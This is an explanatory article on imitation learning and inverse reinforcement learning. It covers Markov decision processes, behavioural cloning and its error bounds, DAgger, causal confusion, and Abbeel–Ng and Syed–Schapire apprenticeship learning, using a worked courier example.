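# Inferring an agent's dynamics and objectives from expert demonstrations

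## What a demonstration shows and what has to be inferred

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of someone performing a task to teach a machine the same task or to find out what the performer was trying to do. It is also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, though both names have narrower senses too. It appeals to engineers because many tasks are easier to perform than to specify. A cook can scramble an egg on camera, but nobody has a good formula for the score a robot should maximise to scramble one well. Economists have worked on a version of this problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, mostly to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that hasn't been tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have converged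 on much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states an expert was in and the actions it took there. The expert is the person or machine whose behavior was recorded, and need not be skilled. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes recordings by how much they contain. The fullest format holds the state, the action and the state that followed, while another holds only pairs of state and action. Some recordings, such as video, hold only the states, so the learner also has to infer the actions. Recordings that include actions show only the action the expert took, not the probabilities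 of the actions it might have taken. A driver who turned right at a junction may have been certain or may have come close to turning left, and a single recording of the turn looks the same in both cases.

None of these formats includes what the expert wanted, how carefully they chose, or what they thought each action would do. An observer has to infer all three, which requires separate terms for each.

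### The Markov decision process

The usual vocabulary is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who makes decisions one after another in a world that responds partly by chance. It consists of:

- states, s, which describe the situation at a given moment;
- actions, a, which are the options open to the decision maker in a state;
- transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
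- a reward, R(s, a), a number for each state and action that stands for what the decision maker is trying to achieve;
- a discount, γ, between 0 and 1, by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 today.

A courier at a depot has one parcel to deliver and can take either of two roads to the customer. The icy road is short, but the van gets through only with probability p and otherwise ends up in a ditch. On the dry road, the van always gets through. The states are the depot, the customer's door and the ditch, and the actions at the depot are the two roads. The reward is −1 for setting out on the icy road, −4 for setting out on the dry road, and V for handing over the parcel at the door. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so γ = 1.

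We can include the value of the delivery in the reward for each road by averaging over outcomes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that such an averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under one particular set of transition probabilities. A single number for the icy road would therefore mix the courier's wishes with the state of the ice, and it would be wrong after a thaw.

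"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that habits, memory and plans can violate this condition if the state leaves them out. If the courier avoids the ice because of a skid yesterday, the state should include that skid.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A courier who leaves the depot by the icy road on four mornings out of five, and by the dry road on the other, has π(icy | depot) = 0.8 and π(dry | depot) = 0.2.

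The value of a state is the total reward that the decision maker can expect from there onwards while following the policy:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E stands for the average over everything left to chance, both in the policy and in the world. (By an unlucky convention the letter does two jobs. V with a state in brackets is a value; V on its own is what the courier's delivery is worth.)

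The Q-value belongs to an action in a state. It is the reward for taking that action now plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads, with the sum running over all possible next states:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For the courier, the icy road has the Q-value −1 + pV and the dry road −4 + V. Subtracting one from the other gives the icy road's advantage:

(−1 + pV) − (−4 + V) = 3 − (1 − p)V

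The icy road saves 3 in costs and loses the delivery with probability 1 − p. With V = 10 and p = 0.9, the two Q-values are 8 and 6, so the icy road has an advantage of 2. This advantage would be zero at p = 0.7.

### From reward and beliefs to a policy

Nobody knows p exactly, so the courier acts on an impression of the ice. The expert's policy therefore depends on the believed dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities the expert acts on, as well as on the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) starts from this dependence.

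Reward and beliefs still do not settle what the expert will do. That takes a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns the two into a policy. The simplest rule is that the expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Under it the courier takes the icy road every morning, since 8 beats 6, and a single morning on the dry road would refute the model. Real records nearly always contain such mornings. A more forgiving rule is softmax choice, or Boltzmann rationality:

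π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, at large positive values the expert almost always chooses the best action, and below zero the expert favours worse ones. Skalse and Abate name another standard model, causal entropy maximisation, which extends the softmax idea to many steps using "soft" Bellman equations.

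With two actions, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × advantage). A courier who takes the icy road 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The icy road's advantage over the dry one is 2, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 4 / 2 ≈ 0.69. As a check, exp(βQ) equals 2 to the power Q at this β, which gives 256 for the icy road and 64 for the dry one. The probability of taking the icy road is then 256 / (256 + 64) = 0.8.

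Machine learning researchers usually attribute the other 20% to error, with the courier misjudging less often when more is at stake. Economists tend to assume that the courier picks the best road every time but knows things the observer does not, such as a bad night's sleep or a rumour about the gritting lorry. Rawat and Rust show how this assumption leads to the same formula. If each Q-value includes a random term that only the expert sees, drawn from a lopsided bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel, and the expert picks the action with the highest total, then the choice probabilities are softmax, with 1/β as the scale of the hidden terms. For a single choice like the courier's, no amount of data on the choices could distinguish the two explanations.

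A behavioural model takes a reward and the agent's believed dynamics and produces a policy. Running that policy in the real environment produces a demonstration. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) call the mapping from inputs to behaviour a planner and the reverse mapping an inverse planner. They also stress the result that an observer cannot infer anything useful from behaviour without assuming something about the planner or its inputs.

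### Three inverse questions

Planning uses a goal and a model of the world to work out a policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat the goal, model and policy as three parts of one problem, in which a researcher who has any two can look for the third. The inverse questions are how to infer the goal from the policy and model, the model from the policy and goal, and both from the policy alone.

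Inferring the reward from the policy and the dynamics is called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an observer knows the courier's 80%, the road costs, β and p = 0.9. The ratio of 4 implies an advantage of 2, so 3 − 0.1V = 2 and V = 10. This answer is unique only because the example leaves a single number unknown. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that no choice of behavioural model makes an unrestricted reward unique, even for an observer who knows the policy exactly. Rewards that fit equally well can also imply different behaviour once the expert's surroundings change, which is a problem because predicting behaviour in new surroundings is a main reason for inferring a reward.

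*From policy and reward to dynamics.* If the observer knows instead that V = 10, the same equation becomes 3 − 10(1 − p) = 2 and gives p = 0.9, which is the courier's belief. Rawat and Rust describe a real case in which economists inferred what professional tennis servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The economists could do so because the reward is hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

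*From policy alone to both.* When p and V are both unknown, the courier's 80% gives only one equation, which fixes only the product (1 − p)V. The shortfall is worse in larger problems. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 free numbers, while a reward table contains 30 and a table of transition probabilities 270. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms behaves as if maximising a unique utility under a unique set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all actions, whereas a policy may give only the favourite, and that most current AI systems do not satisfy the axioms. They add that the method could attribute a goal and beliefs about the world even to an agent that acts at random.

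### Three things called "dynamics"

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "dynamics". Suppose the courier believes the icy road is passable with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.7. "The dynamics" of the trip from depot to door could then mean any of the following.

| Sense | What it describes | Courier's figure | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | What the icy road does to vans | 0.7 | Grit on the ice |
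| Believed dynamics | What the courier expects of the icy road | 0.9 | A weather report |
| Closed-loop behaviour | How often this courier reaches the door, by either road | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76 | Either of these, or a more valuable parcel |

Herman and colleagues write the probability of a recorded sequence as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the true probability of the next state. The reward and the believed dynamics affect only the policy's factors, and the true dynamics affect only the transition factors. In 100 mornings, the courier would set out on the icy road about 80 times and arrive by it about 56 times. The arrival rate, 56 out of 80, gives an estimate of the true probability of 0.7, while the believed probability of 0.9 can be calculated from V, β and the rate of choosing the icy road, 80 out of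 100.

Fitting a model to the recorded transitions, however many there are, does not recover the expert's expectations. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is based on this observation and gives the example of a driver skidding on an icy road. The record contains the skid but not the turn the driver expected to make.

Confusing the two can distort the inferred reward. Suppose an observer correctly measures p = 0.7, wrongly assumes that the courier knows it, and solves 3 − 0.3V = 2 for the delivery's value. The observer gets V ≈ 3.3 instead of 10. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even a mildly wrong transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

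When many roboticists speak of learning dynamics from demonstration, they mean learning closed-loop behaviour. *Multi-CONDOR* (2026), for example, presents a method that learns a function giving the velocity of a movement from its current state alone, so that the motion resembles the demonstrated one and ends at a permitted goal. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) likewise fits what it calls "nominal dynamics" to recorded pairs of state and velocity. Neither function includes a separate action. In decision-process terms, the closed-loop transition probability is the sum of π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) over all actions, which combines the expert's choices with the world's responses. A closed-loop model is therefore enough to reproduce a motion, but not to predict what the same arm would do if someone with different aims controlled it.

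### The families of method

The methods for learning from demonstrations differ mainly in which parts of the chain they write down and which they leave implicit.

- Behavioural cloning predicts the expert's action from the state, as in ordinary supervised learning, and leaves both the goal and the dynamics implicit in the predictions.
- Outcome matching trains a policy until it visits the same states and takes the same actions there as often as the expert, and leaves implicit why those outcomes were worth reaching.
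- Inverse reinforcement learning makes the reward explicit but usually leaves the expert's beliefs implicit, by assuming that they equal the true dynamics.
- System identification estimates an explicit model of the true dynamics from recorded actions and their consequences, and leaves the expert's purpose implicit.
- Belief inference estimates the believed dynamics, usually with the reward given in advance, and leaves implicit every source of systematic error other than a mistaken belief.
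- World-model recovery, the approach of Richens and colleagues, extracts the true dynamics from the choices of an agent that is competent at many goals, and leaves implicit what picture of the world, if any, the agent itself consults.

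## Copying the expert's actions

To clone an expert, the learner starts with a set of candidate policies, Π, and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

π̂ = the policy in Π that maximises Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The probability of a recorded sequence also depends on transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate policy, so the learner can compare policies without a model of the environment. If the courier took the icy road on 80 mornings and the dry road on 20, the sum is 80 log π(icy) + 20 log π(dry), which is largest at π(icy) = 0.8. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers usually minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. This is also maximum likelihood if the expert's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around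 the prediction. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same log-probability objective.

Cloning requires no assumption about the expert's goal, rationality or beliefs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy, good or bad. The method does assume that the expert's choice depends only on things the learner can also see, and it is useful only if the expert is worth copying. A clone of the courier takes the dry road on a fifth of mornings even if the courier did so by mistake. It also keeps doing so after the council has gritted the icy road, because the fitted probabilities don't record why the courier ever avoided that road.

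### Compounding error

A clone learns from states that the expert reached, but when it runs, its own actions determine which states it has to act in. Fox and Boots, in *Learning Dynamic Policies from Demonstration*, give the example of ALVINN, a neural network from 1988 that steered a car from camera images. It occasionally drove closer to obstacles than the human driver ever had, and its training data didn't show how to get away from them.

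The classic bound on the damage follows from a short count. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, let the task last T steps, and suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in the kind of state the expert visits. The chance that its first error comes at step t is at most ε. That error can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps that remain, including its own. Summing over all possible first errors gives

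ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

which is never more than T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, since there are tasks in which the loss really does grow this way.

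With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100, which is the loss from failing at every step, so the bound rules nothing out. The sum above gives 50.5. If the clone never recovers from its first error, the expected loss at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 over the hundred steps. If it could return to the expert's path immediately, the expected loss would be only 1. A clone with 99% accuracy on the expert's states can therefore lose anywhere from 1 to 37 steps on average, depending on how easily it can recover from errors. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, the expected loss is 4.9 steps at T = 100 and 18.8 at T = 200.

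### Asking the expert for corrections

The standard reply to this mismatch between training states and running states is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data so far, retrain, and go back to step 2.

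After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has a total cost no more than uTε plus a constant above the expert's. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate of the best candidate policy on all the collected states, including those the trained policies reached through their own mistakes. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 2, the main term is 2, compared with 100 under the older bound. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, though, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the older one.

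Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. An ordinary clone did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the clone's training data contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

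DAgger requires an expert who stays available throughout training and can judge situations the learner has created. Old recordings therefore aren't enough, and it may be too dangerous to put a human driver into the situations that a half-trained clone creates. DAgger can also need many expert answers. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gave learners a misleading extra input on two standard control tasks. DAgger then needed hundreds of expert answers to do well at driving an underpowered car up a hill, and tens of thousands for a simulated one-legged hopper.

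### When long tasks are no harder to clone

For more than a decade, the T²ε bound was the main theoretical argument for accepting that drawback. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the quadratic growth came from the analysis and the choice of training objective, and that cloning with the log-probability objective can avoid it.

Their proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Up to the first moment when clone and expert choose differently, both have passed through the same states. The probability that they ever disagree during a run is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, and the loss is at most that probability times the largest possible total reward, R_tot. An error rate of 0.01 spread evenly over 100 steps still means that 63% of runs contain an error. But maximum likelihood limits this 63% figure directly, and the limit does not depend on the length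 of the run. For an expert that never randomises, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8 R_tot × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 8.5% of the largest possible reward, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to 1, then R_tot = T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

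The result requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly. The candidates must also share their parameters across time steps, as a single neural network used throughout does. With a separate policy for every step, ln|Π| itself grows with T, so the dependence on T is quadratic again. The formula covers only deterministic experts. For an expert that randomises, such as the softmax courier, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss grows with T². That number grows only linearly with T if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount.

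The predictions held in experiments that met the conditions. Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts that controlled a simulated walking figure and played an Atari game, and the clones' relative losses did not rise with the length of the task. The losses did rise in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated policy.

The same paper proves that, under these conditions, every interactive method has some set of candidate policies on which it does no better than cloning. DAgger can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's early behaviour is intricate but easy to correct for afterwards, since an interactive learner can skip the intricate part and learn the correction. Practitioners rarely know that their network can represent the expert exactly. When it cannot, the horizon may matter again, depending on how one measures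 the mismatch.

### Continuous actions

In their argument, Foster and colleagues count an action as right only if it is identical to the expert's. That works for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, but not for continuous ones, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner that sees n points on a well-behaved curve can approximate the curve to within about 1/n, yet will match almost no new point exactly. A clone with continuous actions is therefore slightly wrong at every step, and the outcome depends on whether these errors fade or grow.

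Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with time even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks geometrically. They construct tasks in which the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and in which the expert is smooth and deterministic. When the clone runs for T steps, its loss is still at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

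The construction uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Near the target, the demonstrations show only up-and-down deviations, so they determine the imitator's response to those but not its response, a, to sideways ones. For one choice of the paper's parameters, a sideways deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. The first system's expert uses a = −1.4 and the second's uses a = 0.9, and each cancels the deviation in one step. Because the demonstrations don't show which system is being controlled, the imitator's best worst-case choice is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. A sideways error of 1 mm then grows to 16 mm in 20 steps. Applying no control would be safe, because in the first system the two directions of motion damp each other, but imitating the up-and-down response removes this damping.

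This lower bound applies to learners that see only demonstrations, do not know the dynamics, and return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with any added randomness the same in every state. The bound holds however such a learner uses the data, so inferring a reward from the same demonstrations would not help. Knowing the dynamics would help, because the learner could then discard every policy that makes the system unstable. If the system may be unstable without any control input, the factor rises to 2ᵀ, again up to a ceiling, and the bound holds for every algorithm and every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

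These are worst cases and do not imply that cloning fails on a typical robot arm. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth when the expert and clone are both smooth and the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. But in their simulations of the difficult system, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while its error in use rose. A controller that issued random actions outperformed every learned policy.

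In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two habits of working roboticists that help with behavior cloning.

In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before looking at the state again. If the system is stable when left alone, deviations have time to die down during each chunk, and the loss in use stays within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task. The chunks must exceed a minimum length, which grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, and the robot must execute them rather than replan at every step. The policy must also be stable in some simulated version of the system, though the simulation need not resemble the real one. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because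 the policy only outputs a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

When the system is unstable without control, chunking is not enough and the demonstrations have to change. In noise injection, the experimenter adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small errors. Some runs should stay free of noise, because the disturbances also shift the expert's average path. The theory requires smooth dynamics and a smooth expert that keeps the system stable. The method needs only one round of data collection and no expert watching the clone. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found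 that it performed as well as more elaborate interactive methods when they used enough noise. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose results were worsened by the poor runs of its early clones.

Chunking can be applied to recordings that already exist. Noise injection cannot, and it also requires an expert who can safely be jostled.

### Seeing too little and seeing too much

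All these results assume that the learner sees whatever the expert's choice depends on. Suppose the courier gets an always accurate road bulletin each morning, and it reports the icy road open on 80% of days. The courier follows it and never misses a delivery. If the learner's data leave out the bulletin, the clone takes the icy road at random 80% of the time and delivers on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 84% of days. More demonstrations would only estimate the 80% more precisely, and DAgger would not help because the expert's corrections depend on the same missing bulletin. The missing information can also cause errors in methods that infer a reward. Many experiments have this kind of mismatch. Ross and colleagues' expert for *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen.

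The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes causal confusion as a problem in which the learner is given everything the expert used but is not told which of its inputs caused the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained to copy the driver with the dashboard in view can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it never starts to brake because the light is off. If the dashboard is hidden, the model has to learn from the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

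Wang and colleagues show the effect in a near-photorealistic driving game, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce their experiment. The experiment compared two clones with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
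| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with more information predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far as the other clone. The collision counts vary so much that they would be weak evidence alone, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. When they printed the previous action on the screen of the video game *Pong*, the clone predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower in the game.

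The previous action often misleads a clone because experts tend to continue what they were doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the result the copycat problem. Objects can also mislead a clone, as in an example from *CIVIL* (2025) where a robot learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl that always stood next to it.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then try out different subsets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. This took tens of trial runs on the simpler tasks, but it requires access to the environment and a score for each run. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where the human expert was looking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers attribute the whole problem to the shift in states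 rather than to causes. On either account, it finds, each known case has needed its own fix or the expensive general remedy of querying the expert, and no fix has been shown to carry over to another case.

### Copying an expert with a memory

Leaving out history can also cause errors, because an expert may act on something it saw long ago. Most clones use only the current observation or the last few. Fox and Boots instead give the policy a hidden internal state that summarises everything relevant in the past, and they estimate it with standard system identification tools.

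Their method rests on a symmetry. An environment takes in actions and produces observations, with a hidden state in between, while a policy takes in observations and produces actions, also with a hidden state in between. An algorithm that identifies the environment from its inputs and outputs will therefore identify the policy if one swaps the two. In the linear case, an expert with a noisy view of the world keeps a running estimate x of the environment's state and acts on it:

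x′ = Ax + Ba + K(o − Cx), with a = −Lx

A and B describe how the environment moves by itself and in response to the action a, and C how its state shows up in the observation o. K sets how far a surprising observation shifts the estimate, and L, which follows from the expert's goal and the dynamics, sets how strongly the expert acts. Substituting the second equation into the first, and ignoring slips in execution, gives

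x′ = (A − KC − BL)x + Ko

The expert's policy is a dynamical system with observations as input and actions as output. The learner estimates this system directly, without a reward or a separate model of the environment. The system can be smaller than a model of the environment, since an expert may use only some of the information available. But its matrix A − KC − BL mixes the environment's dynamics with the expert's sensing and goals. The method identifies the dynamics of the expert's decision-making without trying to separate these parts.

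Fox and Boots tested the idea on a toy slotcar with a motion sensor on its hood. The expert was a robotic system that tracked the car with an overhead camera, which the learner did not have. They recorded 5,000 steps at ten per second, trained on the first half and predicted the expert's actions in the second. Both policies with a hidden state predicted better than the two that used only the previous action and observation, and the flexible nonlinear one did best. They also recorded three flights of a tethered hawkmoth through a virtual forest and trained on two of them. Only the nonlinear policy with a hidden state predicted the moth's turns reasonably well on the third flight.

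Both tests measured only prediction on held-out recordings, and the learned policy never controlled the slotcar or a simulated moth. In the driving game, history also improved this kind of prediction, but the clone that used it drove worse. A hidden state can store the expert's previous action as easily as a useful memory, so better predictions alone do not show that the learned policy would have kept the slotcar running well. Fox and Boots acknowledge that their policies can drift into states the expert never visited and suggest combining the method with DAgger.

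## Matching the outcomes the expert brings about

A learner can try to bring about the same results as an expert instead of copying what the expert does in each state. It runs a policy, counts how often various good and bad things happen, and adjusts the policy until the counts match the expert's. Drift away from the expert's path shows up in these counts, whereas the training objective for copying actions doesn't measure it. But the learner needs some way to find out what its own policy leads to.

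### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea with highway driving in mind. Drivers may not be able to say exactly how they trade off speed, lane, following distance and the risk of a crash, but they can usually list the things that matter. The method therefore starts from k features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state (or a state and an action), such as whether the car has just hit another one. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w:

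R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w · φ(s)

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are.

Suppose the courier works in a winter when the icy road really is passable with probability 0.9, and the two features are "parcel delivered" and "took the short road". With the costs and delivery value from before, a morning is worth 10 × delivered + 3 × short − 4. The courier takes the icy road on 80% of mornings and delivers on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 92% of them, so the expert's feature expectations are μ_E = (0.92, 0.80). They are worth 9.2 + 2.4 − 4 = 7.6 a morning.

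### Searching for a reward that separates expert from learner

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm doesn't know the weights. It keeps looking for weights that would make the expert look better than the learner, and trains the learner until it can't find any:

1. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
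3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat these weights as the reward and compute the best policy for it.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The learner ends up with a list of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average outcomes as close as possible to the expert's.

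Suppose the courier's apprentice starts by always taking the dry road, which gives (1, 0). The expert differs from this by (−0.08, 0.80), a distance of 0.804. The weights that best separate the two point in the direction of this difference, with −0.10 for deliveries and 0.995 for the short road. Under these weights the icy road scores about 0.91 and the dry road −0.10, so the next policy always takes the icy road, which gives (0.9, 1). The expert's point lies on the line segment between the two policies' points, so no weights can score the expert above both. Therefore t = 0 and the search ends. Choosing the icy road with probability 0.8 each morning, and the dry road otherwise, reproduces the expert's feature expectations exactly.

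The algorithm reached this result with a reward that penalises deliveries, although the courier values each delivery at 10. Abbeel and Ng call step 2 an inverse reinforcement learning step, but they warn that it may not find the expert's reward and that their guarantee doesn't depend on doing so.

### Why matching is enough

The guarantee takes one line. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1,

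|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Larger weights therefore give a larger bound. If the apprentice took the icy road on 75% of mornings instead of 80%, its feature expectations would be 0.050 from the expert's. The true weights (10, 3) have length 10.4, so the loss can be at most 10.4 × 0.050 = 0.52. The actual loss is 0.1.

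This argument does not depend on how the expert chose its actions, so the expert need not be optimal, or even be trying to maximise the reward in question. The method still has an implicit model of the expert, which assumes that the goals that matter are weighted sums of the listed features and that the expert's performance is worth equalling. If the courier also avoids driving past a school at eight in the morning, and no feature covers the school, an apprentice can match both numbers and still drive past it at that hour every day. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

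The second assumption matters because the bound limits how much better the apprentice can do than its teacher, as well as how much worse. Always taking the icy road would earn 8 a morning, but the apprentice earns 7.6, the same as its teacher.

The number of demonstrations that is sufficient depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total of a feature, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. This is a very cautious estimate. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm learned all five. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. Lane use matched less closely, as the demonstrator spent 47% of the time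 in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%.

The learner can reach the tolerance in step 3 only if it can do what the expert does. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. He gives the example of a video game in which a human sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The classifier may learn to label whoever collects stars as human. A learner trained on that reward then tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano suggests that the human look at the classifier and stop collecting stars.

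### Doing better than the expert

A designer often knows more than a list of features. Crashes are bad and speed is good, other things being equal. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this knowledge to remove the upper limit on the apprentice's performance. They write every feature so that more of it is better, and assume that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Learning then becomes a game in which the apprentice picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

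v* = max over policies of min over weights of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

The value of this game, v*, is never negative. If the opponent had to fix the weights first, the apprentice could choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not affect the value.

When v* is above zero, the apprentice beats the expert on every feature, and so under every permitted reward. That can't happen with the courier above, because any policy that takes the short, icy road more often also delivers less often. But if, on ten of every hundred mornings, the courier forgets the parcel when the van would have got through, deliveries fall to 82%. An apprentice that remembers the parcel and takes the icy road on 89% of mornings delivers on 91%. It is ahead by 0.09 on both features, so v* = 0.09.

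The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice is doing worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It outputs a mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's method.

Syed and Schapire compared the two in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

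| Demonstrator | Result of matching the expert | Result of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | Medium speed, none of either |
| None | Not possible | Medium speed, none of either |

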